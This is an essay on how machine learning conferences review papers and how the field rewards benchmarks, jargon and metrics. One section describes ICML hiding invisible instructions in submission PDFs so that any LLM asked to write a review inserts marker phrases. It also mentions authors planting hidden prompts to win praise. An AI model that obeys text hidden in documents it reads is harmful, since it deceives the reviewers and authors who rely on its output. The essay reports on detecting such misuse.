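The latest ICML counts come from an ICML fact sheet (2026). The ICML 2025 counts, which exclude desk rejections, come from an official email quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* The ICLR 2025 figures are a third-party count from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics*.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
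|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 414 | 24.7% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | 3,703 | 31.7% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

Submissions to ICML roughly doubled in a single year. Acceptance rates based on all submissions understate the chances of authors who don't withdraw their papers. In 2026, authors withdrew more than 5,000 ICLR submissions, presumably often after bad reviews. According to ICLR, 13,763 papers reached a decision. Of those, 39% were accepted.

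Conferences have found enough reviewers, but inexperience is a problem. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 papers in 2014 and 20,518 for 21,575 in 2025, a slightly better ratio. The 2025 chairs say that recruiting at this scale makes it more likely that novices will handle a paper, and that they had to take many first-time area chairs from people who nominated themselves. Neither consistency experiment covers the years after 2021, so reviews may have become noisier since then.

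Conferences also no longer rely on volunteers. For 2026, ICLR required every submission with a qualified author to have an author registered to review at least three papers. One earlier paper at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal was enough to qualify. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes a similar rule for ICML, under which anyone who submits four or more papers must also help run the review process. These rules are fair to the people who were already reviewing, but they produce reluctant reviewers, many of whom could use a chatbot to write their reviews.

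### Reviews written by AI

ICML 2026 let reviewers choose between two policies on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The strict policy banned any use of LLMs, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their prose. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one.

To detect LLM use, the organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of every submission, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 795 reviews by 506 people under the strict policy contained evidence of LLM use, about 1% of all reviews. A human checked every case. Of the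 506 reviewers, 398 had been nominated to review in exchange for having their own papers reviewed, and ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated.

The real number of violations was probably much higher. The trap worked on most leading models more than 80% of the time, but it mainly caught reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the answer. Anyone who rewrote the output could avoid detection, and word of the trap got out early in the review period. Agarwal and colleagues didn't claim that the offending reviews were bad, only that the reviewers had broken a promise. ICML was using a method that it punishes authors for, though authors hide instructions to get praise and ICML's only left a trace in the review.

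Researchers disagree about conferences' use of hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a critic named Atito calls the method a "poor mechanism" that blames reviewers for bigger problems in peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says it is feasible and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

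ICLR took a softer line on reviews. ICLR (2025) required authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use and take responsibility for the output. Its organisers ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. The organisers were stricter with papers that cited nonexistent publications, a common sign of careless LLM use. At least three people checked each suspect paper, and confirmed cases led to desk rejection.

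ICML's approach is easier to apply consistently, because organizers only have to establish whether someone broke a rule. ICLR's approach deals more directly with authors' concern about whether somebody competent read their paper. But it depends on overworked area chairs, and a fluent machine-written review can look competent to someone who hasn't read the paper closely.

### Collusion and the OpenReview leak

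Some authors and reviewers cheat without AI. In a collusion ring, researchers secretly agree to review each other's papers favourably, typically by bidding for them, which means asking to review them. NeurIPS also has to watch for fake reviewer accounts. In 2025 it gave less weight to bids and more to automatic matching. Its chairs admit that this probably added a different kind of noise, since bids also indicate which papers honest reviewers understand, but they thought the change was worthwhile.

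Anonymity protects reviewers from pressure, but on the morning of 27 November 2025 ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour, but somebody had already collected details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, and the data were circulating online. By the next morning, a commenter had publicly named the reviewers of 600 papers. Some people who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. People may have been exploiting the bug since 11 November. According to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, it exposed people at many conferences.

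ICLR stopped the discussion, assigned every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to what they were before authors replied. An author who had spent two weeks persuading a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase, though the new area chair could still read the exchange. The organisers later found that papers' scores related to acceptance much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. This is weak evidence, because a damaged process could easily produce the same pattern. At NeurIPS, a second review would replace half the accepted papers without visibly changing the overall pattern.

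### Penalties

The penalties have become much more severe. At NeurIPS, people caught colluding can lose all their current submissions and face future sanctions. The organisers may also report them to other conferences and their employers. In 2025 NeurIPS overturned decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if anyone abuses the process for one paper, ICML may reject every paper by any of that paper's authors, even a group leader who knew nothing about the abuse.

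Collective punishment gives senior researchers a reason to supervise. It also penalizes students who merely shared a paper with the offender and may need that paper to graduate. The 497 papers that ICML rejected presumably had many authors who had followed all the rules.

These are the closest thing the field has to professional discipline. They work because researchers need publications, so they have little effect on someone at a frontier lab who has stopped publishing. They also mostly concern fair dealing between researchers. A separate ethics review looks at possible harm to other people.

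### Who may submit

ICLR's newest rules bar anyone from appearing on more than 20 submissions for 2027. The organisers admit that they struggle to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they didn't want a lower limit to hurt junior members of large groups at short notice. The limit affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before.

A second rule, which affects newcomers, lets an author submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with a co-author on the program committee. The organisers concede that the rule will hurt some established researchers from other disciplines. It also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who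 had no part in the work.

In 2026, NeurIPS faced a dispute over nationality and law rather than the quality of papers. Its handbook linked to a US government sanctions tool that covered far more institutions and people than the conference is legally required to exclude. After researchers objected, the NeurIPS Foundation apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and changed the link. It says it welcomes submissions from all compliant institutions, as in earlier years. The foundation still has to follow American sanctions law, so researchers don't control every condition of entry.

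### Whether noise favours safe work

Unreliable review may push researchers towards safe, familiar work, because a student who needs two papers to get a job can't risk a project that reviewers might hate. It can also lead to unusual work being accepted. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it is better that they make different ones, because then no type of paper is rejected every time.

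Which effect is stronger depends partly on how area chairs combine the reviews. Suppose, as an invented example, that two papers each get three reviews and have the same expected score of 6. The familiar paper always gets three 6s, while the strange one gets a 9 from half of all reviewers and a 3 from the rest. If the bar is an average of 6.5, the familiar paper always fails, and if it is 5.5, the familiar paper always passes. The strange paper passes half the time in either case. If the area chair rejects any paper with a 3, the strange paper passes only one time in eight. So noise helps unusual papers when the bar is high and area chairs are willing to side with an enthusiastic reviewer.

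In 2014, reviewers also marked whether each paper was different enough to have a major impact. The two committees' marks correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their ordinary scores. Part of the gap arises because a yes-or-no mark is cruder than a ten-point scale, but the gap still suggests that reviewers disagree about original work rather than being uniformly hostile to it.

Authors whose paper is rejected after mixed reviews can submit it again. In 2021 a paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. A better paper, with a 25% chance each time, has a 58% chance of being accepted within three submissions. At least 427 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other venues, including 72 at AAAI, whose deadline was six days after the NeurIPS decisions.

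The same arithmetic applies to writing more papers. An author who submits three quick papers, each with a one-in-four chance, has a 58% chance of at least one acceptance in a single round, compared with 25% for one ambitious paper that takes as long to write as all three. The ambitious paper would have better odds if reviewers reliably recognised ambition, but the experiments suggest that they don't. ICML describes the resulting cycle, in which noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers and hope for luck. The conference now threatens to reject "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme.

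On balance, noise in reviewing seems to favor submitting many papers more than submitting cautious ones. The two often go together, since familiar work is usually quicker to write. Unusual papers can still be accepted after resubmission, but mainly when researchers have time to keep trying. A professor can wait a year for a paper to find the right reviewers, while a student in the last year of a doctorate may not be able to. NeurIPS has started to offer a separate category for risky ideas with preliminary results, though it tells authors that the bar for acceptance is high.

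### A new topic at the conference

For a new topic such as AI safety, a shortage of expert reviewers is probably a bigger obstacle than noise. The NeurIPS chairs say that even experienced reviewers may struggle with subjects that are still forming a community of experts. A paper on whether a model could deceive its developers may go to someone who works on image classifiers, for example, and who can check the statistics but has to guess whether the question is important.

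Compulsory reviewing should gradually help safety research, because every safety researcher who gets a paper accepted becomes a qualified reviewer. But the limit on newcomers hinders it, because someone who enters through a safety fellowship with no publications can submit only one paper to ICLR without a qualified co-author. Most fellows have a mentor who would qualify, so the limit should mainly affect people working alone.

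Safety researchers should also be careful about reading a rejection as bias against their subject. The conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions, and evidence from NeurIPS suggests that a rejected paper might well have been accepted with other reviewers. Detecting a bias would require comparing many papers. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so somebody could check whether safety papers are accepted less often than other papers with the same scores. That would show whether area chairs treat safety papers differently, but not whether reviewers give them lower scores because they think the whole subject is unimportant.

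## What researchers are rewarded for

Reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is important, but they can easily agree that one system scored higher than another, so a high score helps an author get a paper accepted. Citations are another reward, and most go to very few papers. Among the papers that 12 leading conferences published in 2016, the top 1% had received 53% of all citations by 2022, and the bottom half under 3%.

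### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem for a system to learn, a standard dataset, a way of scoring, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. In MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits. A system learns from one part of the dataset, the training set. Researchers then measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set, which it hasn't seen. Without this split, a system could get a perfect score by memorising the answers.

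A researcher who wants to publish downloads the data, trains a system and compares its score with the best so far, called the state of the art. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the rules as "anything goes" on the training set. If the new score is higher, the author prints it in bold in a table beside the scores of earlier methods, and the next author has to beat it. Hundreds of strangers can work on one problem this way without anyone directing them. They also don't need to pay for data. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha created an early free collection, the UCI repository.

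Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet, although statisticians recommended locking it away because people who can check their score as often as they like will gradually fit their systems to the test. The field made rapid progress with benchmarks anyway, which is why *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

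### How a score settles an argument

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace benchmarking to frustration at DARPA, the US military's research agency. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced benchmarking, and analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. For about three decades from the early 1960s, DARPA gave a few elite AI groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. The leaders of these groups disagreed about what intelligence was and had no common way to test their theories. Some of the officials who funded them lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it partly by how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grant holders in the room reacted.

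In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA official, proposed a speech recognition competition in which each team's program would transcribe recordings that were new to it. The team with the most correct words would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. Two teams entered the first contest, in 1987. Carnegie Mellon's program followed rules written by experts, while the program from the company BBN Technologies used a statistical model that had learned from examples. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, and it beat the rule-based program decisively the following year, when five more teams competed.

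Both camps knew that counting correct words was crude, since it gives a trivial word the same weight as a crucial one, but a second defeat was hard to explain away. They had been arguing partly about how people understand speech. The contest replaced that with the question of which side got more words right, which they could answer in an afternoon.

A shared score speeds up research too. Researchers can learn within hours whether a change helped, keep small improvements that no human judge would notice, and build on a rival's method before anyone has explained why it works. Funders can see what they are getting for their money. One linguist's colleague complained that the contests were like being back in first grade, but grants were scarce, so people took part.

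An unfashionable method can also win on a benchmark. Neural networks were out of favour for years before one won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says there was a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might never have accepted it.

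Koch and Peterson emphasise the opposite effect, that ambitious researchers have a reason to stay close to what already works, because the easiest way to set a record is to change the current best system slightly. In their data, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the number on each rival method stayed roughly flat even though the field was growing fast. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas nobody can plan an intellectual breakthrough. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning made the field more dependent on scores, because these networks are so opaque that researchers struggle to judge them any other way.

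These accounts are compatible. A benchmark is fair to any method that is already good enough to win, whoever invented it. A method that needs ten years of development first is at a much greater disadvantage, because every paper along the way will report a losing score. Neural networks survived such a period because a small group kept working on them anyway.

It is less clear how much of deep learning's dominance comes from benchmarking. Large datasets and fast graphics chips became available at about the same time, and they helped neural networks more than rival methods. Larger networks might have become dominant under any system of evaluation, though later. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to know whether the field would have learned more by spreading its efforts.

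### Who writes the tests

Under benchmarking, whoever creates a popular test largely chooses which problems researchers work on, even in a field that otherwise governs itself. DARPA played this role in the 1980s.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and datasets, to measure how unevenly researchers spread their work across the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if papers on a task use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, a task with five datasets that appear in 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 papers has a coefficient of 0.60 after their correction for small samples. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose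 by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though by less for tasks involving language.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Datasets from twelve institutions, mostly Western companies and elite universities, accounted for over half of the 43,140 uses in the sample.

Researchers also often test systems on data collected for another purpose. In the median computer vision task, about 72% of papers that used a dataset took it from a different task, compared with 27% in the median language task. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it.

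Some of this concentration is useful. Two systems are comparable only if their makers used the same test, and researchers trust a benchmark partly because many people have tried it and found its flaws. Borrowing a dataset can also be sensible, and Koch and colleagues do not call either practice bad in itself. Their catalogue depends partly on volunteers, and it ends in mid-2021, before chatbots changed how researchers evaluate language systems.

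The concentration is more worrying when a dataset's creators have different interests from the people it affects. Of the eight main datasets for face recognition, four were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. One of these, MS-Celeb-1M, had already helped to define what counted as progress in face recognition when it was withdrawn after a controversy over privacy.

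### What papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, tried to identify the field's values from its papers. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded as a value any property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, added values they found in a first batch of ten papers, and then went through the rest. In all, they annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

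The most common values were performance (in 96% of papers), generalisation to new data (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Birhane and colleagues also recorded whether each paper connected its work to a need in society. Of the 100 papers, 68% mentioned no such need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% made a partial case for it, and 4% made a rigorous one. Only two papers mentioned possible harm, and only one of those discussed it.

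Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time about the values in each sentence, but that figure overstates how reliable the annotations are, because most values are absent from most sentences and annotators will often agree on this by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for possible harm. The finding that hardly any papers discussed harm is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage for any one value.

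Authors write these papers to get past reviewers, so the papers are good evidence of what authors think reviewers want but weaker evidence of what authors believe. A researcher who worries about surveillance may still not mention it in a short paper on a faster training method. All 100 papers also came before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking for statements about effects on society, so a later sample would probably mention harm more often.

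The study has no comparison group either. Highly cited chemistry papers might also praise novelty and quantitative evidence and rarely discuss harm. The most cited machine learning papers often describe general tools, such as training methods that work for almost any application, so it would be hard to name one social need that these tools serve. This is a better excuse for not mentioning social needs than for not discussing harms, because general tools can also be used for harmful purposes.

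Most of the papers praised efficiency, yet Koch and Peterson describe a field that in practice gave up efficiency in data and electricity to gain accuracy. Both may be true, because researchers can use what a more efficient method saves to train a larger system.

Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the field defines its main values in ways that favour organisations that are already powerful. This claim depends on their interpretation of the papers, which readers could reasonably dispute. Their data on author affiliations are simpler evidence of growing corporate influence. In 2008 and 2009, 24% of the papers had an author at a company, compared with 55% ten years later.

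### Faults that help a paper get accepted

The rewards affect both which results researchers pursue and how they describe them. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt list four common faults. They took examples from their own papers and those of well-known researchers, to avoid embarrassing students who couldn't easily reply. Examples chosen this way can't show how common the faults are.

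One fault is presenting speculation as explanation. In 2015 two researchers introduced batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train, and said it worked by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. They never defined the term precisely enough for anyone to test the claim. Another paper that year nevertheless described internal covariate shift as a well-known problem. Later work suggests the explanation may be wrong.

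Authors also often fail to establish where an improvement comes from. They change several things at once and credit the most impressive one. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom re-examined a series of advances in language modelling that earlier researchers had attributed to new network designs. The gains came from more careful tuning of the models' settings. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 beat the newer ones.

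The third fault is "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer for mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised him to add equations to a paper because they tend to convince reviewers. The paper that introduced Adam, a very popular training method, included a theorem about a simpler kind of problem than people mainly use Adam for, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. The fourth fault is misleading terminology, such as calling a narrow test "reading comprehension".

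Lipton and Steinhardt aren't certain of the causes, but they suggest the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for short-term attention. Reviewers' preferences would explain a lot. If reviewers want technical novelty, an author who has made one useful change and three useless ones has a reason not to find out which one helps, because the paper would then seem to contribute less.

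Batch normalisation and Adam both remained in use because they improved results. Benchmarks are therefore fairly good at filtering out methods that don't work, but they do little to expose wrong explanations of methods that do.

Even a useless method can appear to improve results. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge papers by their ideas, cites evidence that random variation between training runs can exceed the reported gains. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, running it 20 times and reporting the best result will add about half a point on average without improving the method. Reporting the average of all the runs would remove this advantage.

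### Why authors understate limitations

An author could also admit a study's weaknesses. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, found that machine learning has weak norms for doing this. They were developing exercises to help authors identify and describe limitations, meaning flaws in the research that may affect whether its claims are true. They interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, who each looked for limitations in one of their own papers. They also interviewed six experts from neighbouring fields and surveyed four more machine learning researchers.

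Smith and colleagues saw signs that researchers find it shameful to disclose limitations and fear that doing so will get a paper rejected. Biomedical researchers similarly believe that their chances of publication fall sharply past a certain level of candour. Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier study that identified three ways of writing about limitations. Some authors confess a flaw and apologise for it, others mention it only to dismiss it, and fewer take the useful approach of explaining how it affects the conclusions.

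Most participants volunteered through social media, so they were probably more interested in limitations than the average researcher. If even they worried about being honest, the fear is likely to be widespread. But the interviews only show how authors expect reviewers to react. A conference could run a fairly simple experiment to test whether reviewers mark papers down for frankness. It could give some reviewers a version of a paper with a frank section on limitations and others a version without it, then compare the scores. If the frank version did no worse, publishing that result might do more good than another set of exercises.

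### Rankings that researchers distrust

Leaderboards now rank large language models, and researchers use these rankings to choose a model as well as to claim a record. Some leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed tests. Others, called arenas, rank them by public votes on which of two answers is better.

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, six of them students, about these rankings. Three worked on language, two on how people use computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven knew that companies can tune a model to do well on a fixed test. All eight preferred arenas, although five mentioned that people can manipulate the votes there too.

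The claim that all eight used leaderboards is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and one said they had never checked a ranking. By the study's count, only three used leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew. The paradox probably applies best to the three language researchers, because the people who didn't know about leaderboards mostly worked in other areas.

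Those three also reported the clearest pressure, and all of them said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. The researchers who study how people use computers said that their reviewers accept older models, and the privacy researchers said that theirs care more about formal proofs. A larger sample might find exceptions, but the contrast suggests that publication norms matter more than personal faith in the rankings. A language researcher who considers a leaderboard meaningless still has to include the comparison, because reviewers could reject the paper without it.

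The comparisons also cost money. One participant described reviewers who asked why the researchers hadn't used a larger model, when no university group could have afforded one. Another had stopped competing on crowded benchmarks and looked for areas that the leaderboards covered poorly.

### Does a safety problem need a metric?

Some AI safety researchers want to use these incentives. They argue that machine learning researchers will work on a safety problem once somebody turns it into a metric, a number they can calculate automatically and try to improve.

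They point out that machine learning research is mostly trial and error, so it depends on quick feedback from a score. Human judges are slower, more expensive and less consistent. A metric can also attract researchers who want to publish but don't care about the danger. So work on a new safety problem should start by defining a good metric for it. The metric's dataset may also stay useful after newer methods have replaced the first ones.

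The history of speech recognition supports this argument. In 1969 a senior engineer at Bell Labs compared funding the field to funding schemes to turn water into petrol. The field recovered after DARPA introduced scores. But DARPA also gave grants to the winners, so the scores may only partly explain the recovery.

Robustness to deliberate attack is a closer comparison. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image can make a network misidentify it, and they could easily measure accuracy on such altered images. Many people took up the problem, but progress had been fairly slow by 2022, so a metric can attract researchers to a problem without making it much easier to solve.

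Many metrics never attract researchers. Koch and colleagues found that researchers create many new datasets but mostly use a few established ones. Cost is easy to measure, and seven of the eight researchers in *The Trust Paradox* wanted leaderboards to show it, but the main leaderboards focus on capability. Machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the amount of training data. Koch and Peterson found that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots, although the plots are no harder to make than before. A new safety metric therefore probably needs a sponsor, such as a funder who pays for improvements, a leading lab that reports its own scores, or a conference that accepts papers on the subject. NeurIPS, for example, created a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

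Researchers sometimes work on problems that have no agreed metric. Interpretability, the attempt to understand why a system produces its outputs, has a large literature, but Lipton and Steinhardt note that the word has no agreed meaning. Two papers that appear to address the same question may be about different things, so their results are hard to combine. The lack of a metric seems to have slowed progress on interpretability more than it deterred researchers from working on it.

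Researchers may substitute something measurable for what they care about, and this is the strongest reason for caution. Fairness researchers have borrowed terms such as "disparate impact" from complex legal doctrines and attached them to simple equations about a system's predictions. In 2016, Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined a popular test of reading comprehension and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, while only 2% required several sentences. A system could get a high score on this test without being able to follow an argument across a page.

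Such a mistake could be much more serious in a safety test than in a reading test, where it wastes researchers' time, because a company may release a dangerous system on the strength of the result. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If a system does something disastrous once in a million uses, a test with 10,000 typical prompts has a 99% chance of finding nothing. Researchers can also improve one safety score while making another worse. Some have published record robustness scores for systems whose confidence estimates were less reliable than those of earlier systems. Benchmark designers could reduce this problem by requiring several scores together.

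Metrics should therefore work best for safety problems where a test that is easy to run closely matches the harm. They suited speech recognition because anyone could compare a transcript with what the speaker said. Nobody can make a similar comparison for how an AI system would behave if it were powerful enough to escape human control, so any current score for that has to rely on indirect evidence.

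## Shared vocabulary and the divide between safety and ethics

Machine learning researchers use jargon mainly because it saves time. "We ran an ablation" is quicker to say than "we switched off parts of the system one at a time." Jargon also shows which group a person belongs to. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls being advised at the end of a doctorate in 1990 to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of job applications because AI had a bad name. Over the next decade, machine learning researchers were often quick to explain that they worked on something else. The term AI became common again once deep learning succeeded.

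Jargon can also carry assumptions, which are hard to notice for anyone who uses the words every day.

### Wishful names

In the 1970s, AI programs often contained procedures with names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott (1976), an AI researcher, criticized such names as "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Programmers who call a procedure UNDERSTAND have assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, including themselves. McDermott proposed renaming the procedure G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it performed part of understanding. McDermott expected other fields to have equally bad faults.

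Mitchell thinks the habit has survived in terms such as "machine learning" and in benchmarks named for broader abilities than they test. The usual defence is that these words are shorthand. The DeepMind researchers who said their Go program "thought" it would win knew it had no thoughts like a person's. Mitchell replies that the shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously influence experts too. Her evidence is a set of quotations, such as an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The quotations show how people in the industry talk, but not whether this changed what any expert believed.

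Human terms can also be the most useful ones available for describing language models. *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures how far a text describes things as if they were people, calls this a double bind. Such terms encourage misconceptions, but telling a model to think step by step improves its answers on many tasks, and someone who knew the model only by an arbitrary label such as G0034 would be unlikely to try that.

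Under McDermott's test, researchers can use a human word for what a program does if the evidence would convince a person who hadn't seen the label. Current systems could pass it for far more words than the programs of 1976 could. The test also applies to AI safety, where researchers write about models that "scheme" or "deceive". A model that gives a false answer may be deceiving its users, or it may have picked up a phrase that earned high marks in training. A researcher who calls it deception before ruling out the second possibility has made the mistake McDermott described, although the name expresses a fear instead of a hope.

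### Why critics had trouble being heard

Philip Agre finished a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In a 1997 account, he argued that AI's vocabulary made it very difficult to disagree with the field, and one of his main examples was the word "planning". In a program, a plan was a specific structure of steps to carry out, but AI researchers also used the word for any orderly human behaviour. Agre had filled notebooks with details of how he washed dishes and took out the rubbish, and had concluded that people mostly get through the day by responding to familiar surroundings, without a plan. His colleagues took this as the absurd claim that behaviour has no order at all.

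AI researchers told critics to build something better. Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, produced Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising. But researchers could describe almost any new program in the old vocabulary, as having knowledge and executing plans, and then conclude that it was nothing new.

Agre admitted that for years he could read philosophy only as if it were the specification for a machine. He also came to think that Pengi was a less radical alternative than he had hoped, and that researchers cited it partly because the US military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masis (2025) reconstructs Agre's proposed remedy, a "critical technical practice" in which AI researchers would examine the metaphors and assumptions behind their own systems.

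This is one person's memory of one laboratory, and the demand for a working system had considerable merit. Statistical speech recognition and neural networks both won acceptance by meeting it. But their supporters and opponents agreed on what counted as success, whereas someone who thinks the score measures the wrong thing can't prove it by getting a higher score.

### What the builders left out

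The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent a long time among people who built expert systems, programs that gave advice by following rules. The builders typically derived these rules from interviews with a specialist, such as a doctor. Forsythe noticed that when the builders described their own work, they systematically left out much of the talking and organising that made building a system possible, which they did not count as work.

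Forsythe connected this with a well-known weakness of expert systems, which did well within their subject but failed abruptly just outside it. The builders called this falling off the "knowledge cliff" and thought the problem was purely technical. Forsythe thought it also came from their assumptions, including those about what to ask specialists. They looked for knowledge that a specialist could state as a rule, and missed much of what a doctor does without thinking about it. Mitchell's history of the field gives a similar explanation, that expert systems failed because the specialists relied on common sense that nobody had programmed.

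Modern systems learn from examples, so they can pick up much that no specialist could put into words. Someone still has to decide which examples to collect and which answers count as correct. Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights* draws on more recent fieldwork in computer vision laboratories and covers how researchers build benchmark datasets.

### What counts as AGI

The most disputed term in the field is probably "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's range of abilities. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system that outdid the best scientists at research but couldn't stack shelves or bathe a patient would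 meet Field's definition but might not meet OpenAI's. Two people could therefore agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

Some researchers would like to drop the term, partly because it encourages people to see every advance as progress towards a single goal. Mitchell cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart, who compared it to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon. AI has advanced much faster since Mitchell wrote than this comparison would suggest, but that doesn't settle which abilities the term covers.

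The case for keeping the term "AGI" is that people who want to prepare for much more capable systems need a name for them before anyone knows exactly what they will be like. That seems right, provided that whoever uses the term defines it. Field points out that experts' survey answers depend on which definition the survey uses, so a forecast date for AGI means little without one.

### Who knows the vocabulary of AI safety

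Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much about the risk from AI, and whether the disagreement is related to how well they know the safety literature. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Participants rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

Four of the terms came from AI safety. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The middle column below is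 what remains after subtracting the two figures Field reports.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The 21% are those who said they knew it fairly well or well, and some of the 63% had heard of it too.

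The other four terms came from ordinary machine learning. Everyone knew something about machine learning algorithms, and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard of it, though many of them have probably done it for years. It is the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. So a person who doesn't recognise a term may still know the idea. For example, 51% of participants agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence, but fewer than half as many knew the term well.

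That was one of nine statements that participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The last three columns are average ratings.

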